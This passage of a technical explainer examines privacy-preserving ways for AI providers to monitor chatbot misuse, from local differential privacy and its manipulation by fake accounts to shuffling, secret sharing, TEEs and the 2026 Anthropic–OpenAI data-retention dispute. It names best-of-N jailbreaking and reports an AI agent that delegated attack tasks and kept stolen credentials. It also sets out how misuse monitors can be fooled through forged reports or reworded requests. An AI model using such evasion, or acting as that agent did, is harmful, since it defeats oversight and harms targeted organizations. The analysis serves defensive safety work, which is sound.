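Hiding a harm takes even fewer people if those responsible for it modify their own apps. An honest affected user adds one to the estimate on average, while one whose app always sends "no" subtracts 0.58. Suppose the number of affected users rises from 100,000 to 120,000. If about 12,600 of the 20,000 new ones made their apps always send "no", the estimate would stay at about 100,000. If all 20,000 did, it would fall to about 88,000.

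With more categories, the choice of randomizer matters. Formulas from Cao and colleagues give the number of users that one fake account can add to the estimated count for a chosen rare harm at ε = 1.

| Categories | Generalized randomized response | Optimized unary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 1,024 | 596 | 3.2 |

For nine categories, generalized randomized response has a slightly smaller standard error than unary encoding, but it gives a fake account almost twice as much influence over the estimate for one harm. A developer that expects manipulation might accept the extra noise of unary encoding. However, a unary report can contain several 1s, so one account could add 3.2 users to the estimate for each of eight harms at once.

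### Limits that apply to every local method

A better randomizer cannot remove this weakness. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that when users send their reports without any back-and-forth with the collector, *m* dishonest users out of *n* can shift an estimated share by an amount on the order of *m*/(ε*n*). If those users followed the randomizer and lied only about their labels, they could shift it by at most *m*/*n*.

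The privacy guarantee makes the estimate vulnerable to false reports because it requires each report to be almost independent of the truth. A large change in people's behaviour produces only a small change in the reports, so the collector has to treat small changes in the reports as evidence of large changes in behaviour. Cheu and colleagues also prove that the collector cannot reliably tell a manipulated population from an honest one in which the share really is higher.

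For a distribution over *d* categories, the possible shift, summed over all categories, grows to about *m*√*d*/(ε*n*). With a hundred times as many categories, a tenth as many liars can cause the same total shift.

Cao and colleagues tested attacks on census data from about 390,000 people in 102 cities. When 5% of accounts were fake, the estimated combined share of ten chosen cities rose by between 118 and 272 percentage points, depending on the randomizer. A developer would notice these results because a share can't exceed 100%, but a more careful attacker could keep the increase believable.

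They also attacked a method that, like the one Google used for Gboard, finds common words by building them up from their beginnings. When 5% of accounts were fake, all ten items they chose entered the top 20. Someone could use this attack to fill a developer's list of new words with made-up words and push out a real one, such as "skydrop".

Attackers have more options when users report repeatedly over time. *Fine-grained Manipulation Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Data Streams* (2025) describes how fake users can steer the published estimate towards a different chosen value at each time step. An attacker could use this to make a false rise look gradual and natural. Fake accounts could also hide a real rise in harm by sending "yes" for a year, so that the developer includes them in the usual level, and then stopping just as the harm begins.

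### Making devices follow the randomizer

*Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) uses cryptography to enforce the randomizer. The device and the server exchange messages that let the server check that the report came from the randomizer, without learning the true label. The device does not learn which report the server received, so a dishonest user cannot keep restarting the exchange until the server receives the report they want.

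A user can still feed a false label into the procedure, but a false "yes" then adds only one user to the estimate on average. At ε = 1, the 20,000 fake accounts would add 20,000 users instead of 31,600, which is still 2.1 standard errors. The benefit is much larger at ε = 0.1, where the fake accounts' effect falls from 210,000 users to 20,000, which is a fifth of a standard error. Fake accounts that claim "no" add nothing on average, so offenders could hide themselves but no longer cancel out other people's reports.

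Kato and colleagues describe the extra computation as acceptable. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation as another way to enforce the randomizer, in which the device proves that it is running the approved code. Neither method detects whether a conversation was sincere. Someone with an unmodified app could still stage harmful conversations, or word real requests so that the classifier misses them.

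### Looking for fake accounts

Fake reports sometimes differ statistically from honest ones. With optimized unary encoding, honest reports contain varying numbers of 1s, but the fake reports in earlier attacks all contained the same number. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to find fake users. Its method had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. The score fell to 0 when the number of 1s in fake reports varied as it does in honest ones.

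Li and colleagues therefore also test the estimates as a whole. The true counts of all categories cannot add up to more than the number of users, so if the larger estimates exceed that number in total, someone may have inflated them. In tests against the harder-to-spot attack, this check was right every time when 5% of users were fake. When 1% were fake, its accuracy ranged from 98% down to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The 20,000 accounts in the example are only 0.02% of users.

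Neither check helps with a yes-or-no label. A report contains a single answer, so it has no internal pattern to examine, and the estimates for "yes" and "no" always add up to the number of reports. Even when a check finds an attack, collecting the data again uses more of the honest users' privacy budget.

Comparing groups of accounts is more promising. Suppose all 20,000 fake accounts are among 2 million opened in the past month. They would raise that group's estimate by 23 standard errors, while the estimate for older accounts would stay the same. The safety team would then know to investigate the newer accounts, though the difference would not prove fraud, because a real harm might spread among new users first. An attacker could avoid the check by buying or stealing older accounts.

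The server should also accept only one report per account in each period, since otherwise a single modified app could send all 20,000 reports. The developer could also count only subscribers who pay $20 a month. The attack would then cost $400,000 a month, but the estimate would exclude people who use the service for free.

Blocking suspicious accounts after a trial round is less reliable. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026), which studies a related design, points out that attackers can behave honestly in the first round and cheat in the second.

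### Letting the provider add the noise

If the provider of a hosted model runs both the classifier and the randomizer, users cannot forge reports. They can influence a label only through what they write, so a fake account adds at most one user to the estimated count on average, and only if it holds a conversation that the classifier flags. The provider can also use its existing fraud checks to exclude automated accounts before randomizing. Together, these measures remove most of the risk of false reports without special cryptography.

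In return, users have to trust the provider to add the promised noise and delete the text, and they cannot easily check whether it has done so. Outside researchers can reverse-engineer an app on their own phones, but they cannot inspect a company's servers without its cooperation.

### Testing whether the randomizer keeps its promise

A developer can publish a correct proof of privacy and still ship code that doesn't match it. To find such errors, an auditor can run the code many times on known values. Arcolezi (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, describes an open-source tool for this called LDP-Auditor. An attack program sees only the noisy reports and guesses the true values. Let *p̂*₀ be how often it guesses *v* when the truth is *v*, and *p̂*₁ how often it guesses *v* when the truth is another value. The measured privacy loss is

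$$\varepsilon_{emp} = \ln\frac{\hat{p}_0}{\hat{p}_1}.$$

With the 0.75 spinner, this gives the correct value, ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Suppose a programming error makes devices with a true "yes" report "yes" 90% of the time. Counting only "yes" reports gives ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.3, while counting "no" reports gives ln(0.75/0.1), or about 2.0. The real ε is the larger number, so the auditor has to test every possible report.

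Arcolezi found an error in version 1.1.2 of pure-LDP, a Python package. The package's unary encoding first set random bits to 1, sometimes including the bit for the true category. It then set the true category's bit to 1 with the intended probability but did not reset it to 0 otherwise, so that bit was 1 too often.

For optimized unary encoding, the package's actual ε was ln(*e*^ε + 2) instead of ε. A developer who chose ε = 1 would have got about 1.55, and one who chose 0.1 would have got about 1.13, more than 11 times the intended privacy loss. At ε = 5 the difference would have been barely noticeable. The error would also have inflated every count by 58% at ε = 1. The package's authors fixed it after Arcolezi told them.

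An audit can show that code leaks more than promised, but it cannot prove that the code doesn't. At a claimed ε of 2, the measured loss was close to 2 for generalized randomized response but only half or a quarter of the claimed value for some other methods. Arcolezi suggests that such measurements can help developers avoid adding more noise than necessary. Reducing noise on this basis is risky for records that someone might keep for years, because a low reading may only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet. An audit that measures a quarter of the claimed ε when the code is correct could also miss an error that doubles the real loss.

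Auditors should test the program that users actually install, because the records they check can be misleading. *PEEL* (2025) describes attacks that rewrite the randomizer while those records still show the agreed budget. Tests of single reports also miss what someone could learn from many reports together. Arcolezi mentions an attack that uses a person's reports about different emojis to infer which skin tone they prefer. Reports about several related harms could reveal a user's general problem in the same way.

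### What researchers found in Apple's software in 2017

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use LDP, but did not say how much privacy loss it allowed. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching the reports it produced.

Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total ε of 16 a day: two new words at ε = 2 each, plus ten links into apps, one emoji and one search record at ε = 1 each. The links did not yet work on Macs, so the actual limit there was 6 a day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, it was 14.

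Apple renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused part. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days could then send 20 emoji reports within two days. An allowance of 16 a day would add up to 5,840 over a year. Apple attached no user identifiers to the reports, which should make it harder to combine one person's records, but Tang and colleagues left measuring that benefit to future research.

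They also found that reports included the feature name and the keyboard language in plain text. A harm monitor would similarly reveal the topic of a conversation if devices sent a record headed "self-harm" only after a relevant conversation.

Apple built in some protection against tampering. For example, its software refused to submit data with an ε above 2. But anyone with administrator access could edit the remaining privacy budget stored on the computer, so a collector should also enforce the limit on its server.

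Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its code and let users control the rate of privacy loss. They warned that Apple could otherwise raise the rate without anyone noticing. A test version of iOS 11 already allowed a daily privacy loss at least 29 higher than before.

These figures come from old software and don't show Apple's current settings. In 2025 Apple described a threshold of hundreds of people per term, but users can't work out their own privacy loss from a threshold like this. They need ε and the period it covers, both of which Google has published for Gboard's word discovery. Independent audits have also become easier, although Arcolezi deferred work on the methods Apple uses to compress its reports.

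### Signs of failure in the data

The table assumes ε = 1 and, unless it mentions categories, a yes-or-no label that applies to 0.1% of users.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts always send "yes" | The estimate rises mainly among new accounts, or more than 73% of a group's reports are yeses |
| Many users modify the app to send "no" | Clearly fewer than 27% of a group's reports are yeses |
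| People stage conversations or word them to avoid the classifier | The noisy reports show no sign of it |
| Some accounts send extra reports | The server receives more reports than it has eligible accounts |
| The randomizer adds no noise | The share of yeses falls from about 27% to 0.1%, and the corrected estimate is about −58% of users |
| Unary encoding doesn't reset the true bit | The estimates for all categories add up to about 158% of users |
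| Devices exceed their privacy budget | Devices send more reports than the published limit allows, while the totals only become more precise |
| Devices report only after certain conversations | The number of reports rises and falls with the harm |

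## Getting more accurate totals without trusting the collector

For 100 million users at ε = 1, LDP can reliably detect a harm only if it affects at least about 31,600 of them. A trusted party that counted the true answers and added noise once could detect a harm that affects only about five. LDP needs so much noise because each answer has to be safe to hand to the developer on its own. Three other designs keep individual answers from the developer with much less noise, but users have to trust another company or a chip maker.

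These designs give a central privacy guarantee, which covers the results that reach the developer. The guarantee often allows a small probability of failure, δ. This version, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines ε. The shuffling examples below use a δ of one in a billion.

### Mixing the reports

In the shuffle model, each device randomizes its answer, encrypts it so that only the developer can read it, and sends it to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler removes internet addresses and other identifying details, waits until it has many reports, puts them in random order and forwards them. The developer can read every answer but doesn't know who sent it.

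Very little noise is then enough to hide one person's answer. Suppose each device gives the wrong answer once in about 200,000 reports, which is a local ε of 12.2. Among 100 million users, about 490 people without the label will still send a "yes", and that number typically varies by 22 in either direction by chance. One affected person adds one more "yes", which the developer can hardly detect against that variation.

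*Amplification by Shuffling* gave the first general proof of this effect. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, proved a much stronger bound for large values of the local ε, written ε₀. Suppose *n* users send reports through an ε₀-LDP randomizer and a shuffler mixes them. Let *p* = *e*^ε₀/(*e*^ε₀ + 1), which is the chance of a true report under randomized response, and let *r* = *e*^ε₀/*n*. The result then satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

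$$e^{\varepsilon} \le 1 + 8\,(2p-1)\left(r + \sqrt{r\,\ln(4/\delta)}\right),$$

provided that *r* is at most 1/(16 ln(2/δ)). The proof treats each other user's report as a possible "clone" of the report that the protected user would have sent. Each report is a clone with probability at least *e*^(−ε₀), and the condition on *r* ensures that there are enough clones to hide among.

The table applies the bound to 100 million users. Its last column shows what a "yes" would reveal about its sender if the shuffler failed.

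| Local ε₀ | Central ε after shuffling | Detection threshold | A "yes" without the shuffler multiplies the odds by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 31,600 users | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 4,500 users | 55 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 600 users | 3,000 |
| 12.2 | 1 | 73 users | 200,000 |

The last row has the same central ε as a trusted counter at ε = 1, and its threshold is more than 400 times lower than under LDP. The threshold also hardly depends on the number of users. With a million users instead of 100 million, each device adds more noise, but fewer devices add it, so the threshold is still about 73.

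Shuffling helps with weekly reports too. If every device reports each week with ε₀ = 3.4, the central budgets for 52 weeks add up to about 1, and each week's threshold is about 6,200 users. Under LDP with the same yearly budget, the best simple design had each user report in one random week, and its threshold was 230,000 users.

The developer must not be able to link a user's reports from different weeks, and the reports must not contain anything that sets a user apart. If devices attach their country in plain text, each user hides only among people in the same country. In a country with a million users, ε₀ = 12.2 produces only about five false yeses, far too few to hide a real one. Tang and colleagues found that Apple's reports included a label of this kind, the keyboard language.

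Users also have to trust that the shuffler won't reveal to the developer who sent what. A separate company could run it, or the developer could run it in protected hardware. Apple and Google used amplification by shuffling in the analytics for their Covid-19 exposure notifications, according to *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025).

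### Tighter bounds on shuffling

The formula above overstates the privacy loss. Su and colleagues instead compute a bound for the specific randomizer the devices use. Their values of ε are at least 10% lower than earlier ones, and up to 50% lower when the local ε is large and there are few users. A developer can use the difference to add less noise.

They also report a flaw in a central proof of a 2023 paper that claimed tighter bounds than *Hiding Among the Clones*. The corrected general bounds hold only for some randomizers, and at least one later paper relied on the faulty argument. Developers who already use shuffling should therefore check which theorem their privacy software uses.

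The local ε alone does not determine how well shuffling works. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, show that with many users, the best general bound depends on a single number for each randomizer, the shuffle index χ. The central ε is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\chi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}$$

when δ is on the order of 1/*n*. Two randomizers with the same local ε can have different indexes. Generalized randomized response, for example, gains more from shuffling when it has more categories. The analysis also covers Gaussian noise, which satisfies no finite local ε without a δ but still gains privacy from shuffling.

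*Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) derives the smallest possible error for yes-or-no counts when each user sends one message. This error approaches a constant as the number of users grows. At ε = 1 and the same δ, devices would need to send only about 60 false answers in total, which lowers the detection threshold from 73 users to about 25. For 100 million users, that means a local ε of about 14. Shvets also proves that other randomizers can sometimes achieve lower error than randomized response, but their advantage becomes negligible when δ is very small.

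### Splitting each answer between two servers

Secure aggregation lets servers compute a total without access to the individual answers. One way to do this is secret sharing, in which each device splits its answer into two random-looking numbers and sends each to a different server.

In the example below, three users answer yes, no and yes, which their devices write as 1, 0 and 1. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 101 counts as 1. Each device picks two numbers, the first at random and the second so that they add up to its answer.

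| User | Answer | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Server A sees 37, 82 and 5. It can't infer anyone's answer from these numbers, because any number was equally likely whatever the person answered. Each server sends the developer only the last two digits of its total. The developer adds 24 and 78 to get 102, and again keeps only the last two digits, which gives 2, the number of people who said yes.

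A dishonest device could split the number 50 instead of 1, and neither server would detect it. A system called Prio solved this by having each device attach a proof that its answer is valid. The servers check the proof by exchanging short messages, without revealing the answer. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a faster version, Prio3. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how devices and servers exchange the messages. Both are still drafts, and the second is meant to become an internet standard.

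The developer now learns the exact total, which can expose someone. If it creates 999 fake users whose answers it knows and adds one real user, it can subtract the fake answers from the total to get the real one. The drafts set a minimum number of reports per total, but fake reports count towards it, so the servers also have to add noise. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add enough noise to provide the whole guarantee on its own, because the other server might tell the developer what noise it used. At ε = 1, with noise from both servers, the threshold is about six users.

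Secret sharing also handles users who show several harms at once, because one variant of Prio3 accepts a list of yes-or-no answers. If a user can say yes to any of eight harms, the servers must add eight times as much noise to each count, which gives a threshold of about 50 users per harm. Under LDP, asking each device about one randomly chosen harm gives a threshold of about 89,000. Poplar1, another scheme in the draft by Barnes and colleagues, lets the servers count how many strings start with a given prefix, so it could search for unfamiliar words like "skydrop" without local noise.

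Privacy depends on at least one of the two servers following the rules. The developer can run one if an independent organization runs the other, but the two must also avoid sharing suppliers. If both store their numbers unencrypted with the same cloud company, that company can combine them to recover the answers. An accurate total requires both servers to follow the rules, because either can change the result by any amount, and privacy noise doesn't prevent this.

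The servers can add up labels but cannot read conversations. Software on the device or at a company's gateway still has to decide whether a conversation is harmful, and nobody can later recheck the decision against the text.

### Counting inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run more complicated software on the original text. Google used confidential federated analytics to find new words for its Gboard keyboard. That system relies on one program, which Van Overveldt and Ramage call the ledger, to control the decryption keys.

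Before uploading anything, the device checks that the ledger is genuine. The ledger runs in a TEE whose processor signs a statement of exactly which firmware, operating system and software it is running, a process called attestation. The device also checks that the ledger's software and the rules for using the data appear in Rekor, a public log that nobody can alter without being detected. Outsiders can look up the same entries, read the source code and confirm that it produces the program in the log.

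The device then encrypts its data with a key from the ledger and attaches a list of permitted processing steps, which for Gboard are the counting, noise and threshold described earlier. The ledger releases a decryption key only to a program that is on the list and can prove through attestation that it is running in a TEE. Google's analysts receive only the final noisy result.

The ledger also has to keep track of which analyses it has already allowed. Otherwise an analyst could run the same analysis a thousand times on the same data and average out the noise. If the ledger crashed, the keys would be gone and nobody could decrypt the uploads, so Google runs copies of it on several machines that keep a common record.

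With noise added once inside the TEE at ε = 1, the detection threshold for 100 million users is about five.

### Google's language model inside a TEE

In October 2025 Google extended this design from words to whole texts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which a language model inside the TEE reads each record and answers a preset question, such as "what topic is being discussed?" or "is the user frustrated?" Another program in the TEE totals the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the TEE.

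Google first used the system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes recordings. Users who have agreed to help improve the app upload some of their transcripts, encrypted. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, sorts them by topic. A model in the TEE can also grade the phone's summaries, which lets Google evaluate the summary feature on real transcripts without reading them.

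A safety team could ask the model whether a conversation shows signs of suicidal planning. Google's engineers can change the question often without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise and the limit on each user's influence apply to any set of answers. Even a question written to single out one user would produce only a noisy count. Once someone heard of "skydrop", the team could add a question about it the same week, without waiting for a new classifier to reach every phone.

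The published chart of Recorder topics uses ε = 1 for everything a user contributes, but Lagzdin and Ramage don't say how often Google may repeat the analysis. The model is also small, and they leave faster AI chips to future work. If the TEE can handle conversations from only a random 1% of users, about 700 of the 100 million users must be affected before the count reliably shows the harm.

With a hosted chatbot, analyzing a copy of the conversation in a TEE protects users from the provider only if the provider deletes the readable original or also runs the chatbot in a TEE.

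### Attacks on protected hardware

Users of this design have to trust the chip maker. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that Intel manages a global key for signing attestations in its TDX technology, while AMD puts a separate signing key in each chip during manufacturing. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign a statement that an approved program was running when it wasn't, and devices would upload their data to the wrong program.

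In 2025 researchers published two attacks that require placing a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the fact that current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted memory and works out secrets from the repetitions. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same physical memory location. A real fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware. Intel's older Client-SGX resisted such attacks by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

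Attackers need physical access to the server for this, which rules out most hackers. But the TEE is supposed to keep out the developer, and a developer with its own data centers can open its own machines. It could rent servers from an independent cloud company instead, but users would then have to trust that company not to help the developer.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Google says in its posts that its systems use AMD's SEV-SNP, but not which generation of processors, so it is unclear whether this attack would have worked on them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites further attacks from 2025 on both Intel's and AMD's technology. A developer that relies on TEEs should expect to replace or update them repeatedly, and to stop uploads when researchers find a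 new attack.

### What limits accuracy once the noise is small

The table compares the designs for 100 million users and one yes-or-no label. The third column assumes a new total every week for a year and a limit of ε = 1 on each user's privacy loss over the whole year.

| Design | Threshold for one count | Weekly threshold | Who could expose individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP | 31,600 | 230,000 | Nobody, beyond what ε allows |
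| Shuffling | 73 | 6,200 | The shuffler and the developer together |
| Secret sharing | 6 | 340 | The two servers together |
| TEE | 5 | 240 | The chip maker, or whoever breaks into the TEE |

These thresholds include only the privacy noise. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users, the number of false flags varies by about 316 from week to week by chance. The real threshold for a single count is then about 1,000 users with any of the three alternatives to LDP, even if the developer knows the false-flag rate exactly. If the developer's estimate of that rate is off by 0.01 percentage points, the count is off by 10,000. The difference between five and 73 matters only for detectors that almost never make mistakes, such as those that match uploads against known abuse images.

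Fewer false reports are also needed to change the total noticeably. To reach the detection threshold, an attacker needs 20,000 fake accounts under LDP at ε = 1, but only six with secret sharing. Prio3's proof prevents a single report from counting as more than one user. However, Geoghegan and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether a valid answer is true, and that one dishonest device can send many reports. The developer therefore still needs logins and limits on how often each account reports.

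### The case for keeping LDP

With LDP, users have to trust only the software on their own device, or their company's gateway if the gateway adds the noise. *Amplification by Shuffling* explains that a single report stays protected even if it becomes public and everyone else colludes against its sender. This protection doesn't depend on a second company staying independent or a processor staying secure.

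The difference matters most when someone seizes or steals the data. A court could order the operators of both servers in a secret-sharing system to hand over their numbers before deleting them. Someone who had kept encrypted uploads to a TEE and later obtained the keys could read the transcripts, which are far more revealing than a list of labels. No key can turn a log of LDP reports back into true answers, and the noise stays in the log whatever attacks researchers discover later.

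LDP often provides less protection than this suggests. The same paper notes that monitoring systems collect many related reports from each user, and that their operators therefore already rely on the reports being anonymous. Gboard's users got a much stronger guarantee when Google replaced LDP with a TEE, although that guarantee depends on AMD's chips. LDP is most convincing for a common harm on a very large service, where a few reports per user with a small ε are enough.

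A developer can also combine local noise with another design. Feldman and colleagues describe the local guarantee as an extra layer of protection that central differential privacy lacks. With shuffling, the developer can choose how much of that protection remains if the shuffler fails. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and someone obtains one week's reports with the senders' names attached. At a local ε of 12.2, a user who sent a "yes" would have a 99.7% chance of being one of those 0.15%. At a local ε of 4, the chance would be about 8%, and the developer could still detect a harm that affects 4,500 of its 100 million users.

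## Identifying misuse that shows only across linked records

Shuffling, secret sharing and protected hardware make totals more accurate, but some serious misuse is visible only when one actor's requests are read together. In those cases, the developer needs to know which accounts are involved, and even a precise total doesn't show that.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch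 rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why no private total can name an offender

Suppose a system links everyone's records and decides which accounts to investigate. If its decisions satisfy user-level ε-differential privacy, then for any account

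$$\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{attacker's records}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless records}].$$

The inequality also holds with the two kinds of records swapped, and for the probability of *not* flagging the account. At ε = 1, a system that wrongly flags one harmless account in a million can catch at most 2.7 attackers in a million. At the same ε, a system that catches 90% of attackers has to flag at least 73% of harmless accounts. Catching 90% with only one false flag per million harmless accounts requires an ε of at least 13.7. A flag can then be 900,000 times as likely for an attacker as for a harmless user, so the guarantee no longer hides who the attackers are.

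This limit applies wherever the noise is added. A system can identify an attacker only if its output changes a great deal when that person's records change, and differential privacy limits that change. A trusted program could still link each account's conversations, count the accounts that match an attack pattern, and report a total such as 50, give or take one or two. Separate totals for each account would not reliably show which ones match, because each true answer would be zero or one and the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4.

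Under LDP, a device that labels one conversation at a time would label both of Houze's conversations "no harm". The device could compare its user's conversations before choosing a label, but it has no access to what the same attacker does through other accounts on other devices.

Event-level privacy can expose heavy users, such as someone who sends hundreds of variations of a jailbreak prompt. But at a small ε, the attacker in Houze's example, who had only two conversations, would stay hidden.

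A developer that wants to find such attackers therefore needs someone to keep identifiable records for a while. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about who should keep them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so safety software could check each request as it came in but had no record of earlier requests to compare it with. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this option for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required all prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days on every platform.

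Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set out the original terms. Employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

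Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, objected strongly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock had guaranteed that model developers would not see customers' data, which had helped it pass companies' legal and security reviews. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, then told customers that their data would leave its security boundary. Customers would have to amend contracts and list Anthropic as another company that processed their clients' data. One commenter had an agreement that covered health data with AWS but not with Anthropic. A cloud security researcher warned that US authorities could demand European companies' retained data from Anthropic.

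The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. Anthropic still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

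### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

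When the software finds a possible threat, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may share content with OpenAI to appeal a decision.

The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

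An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) said that, at that point, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. The analyst added that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. A customer can store its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of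 stolen credentials.

Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customers had told Anthropic that human review was useful but that their own staff had to do it, because strict rules govern who may see legal files or drug-safety reports. This gives customers more work because, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, their own security teams now have to deal with the alerts.

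The 30-day rule is still the default for customers who do not use the new system, though its terms vary by platform. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now keeps the retained data and does not share it with model developers, and AWS staff may review flagged traffic.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
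| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What reaches the developer | Prompts and responses, unless a cloud provider keeps them | The category and severity of an alert | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved staff at Anthropic or AWS | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |
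| Exceptions | Anthropic can keep flagged or legally required content for longer | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material | On Bedrock, AWS may keep and review such images |

### How far the two systems have been rolled out

Anthropic's system reached business customers in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta that works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. When the software finds a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses.

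Meanwhile, eligible customers could use the Fable models without data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement to customers' internal business applications, and checks on individual requests still apply. On Bedrock, the arrangement ends on December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days.

OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper that month. Its developer documentation now lists an option called Private Retention and another called ZDR with Private Safety Processing, which requires customers to set up their own storage. It is unclear how many customers use either option, or whether the white paper has appeared.

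### The case for letting the developer see the content

A person who reads a flagged conversation can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged this even as it made review by its own staff optional. False alarms could be a serious problem because real attackers are rare. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless users, yet just 8% of the users it flagged showed the harm. Linking requests should raise that share, but a developer that sees only "cyberattack, high severity" cannot tell a real attack from a company testing its own defences. If the developer suspends the account, the customer may have to appeal by handing over the content it wanted to keep private.

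Readable records also help investigators understand a new kind of attack and update the classifiers. If every customer keeps its own records, an attack spread across several companies may be harder to recognize. Neither announcement makes clear whether the software can link different customers' accounts.

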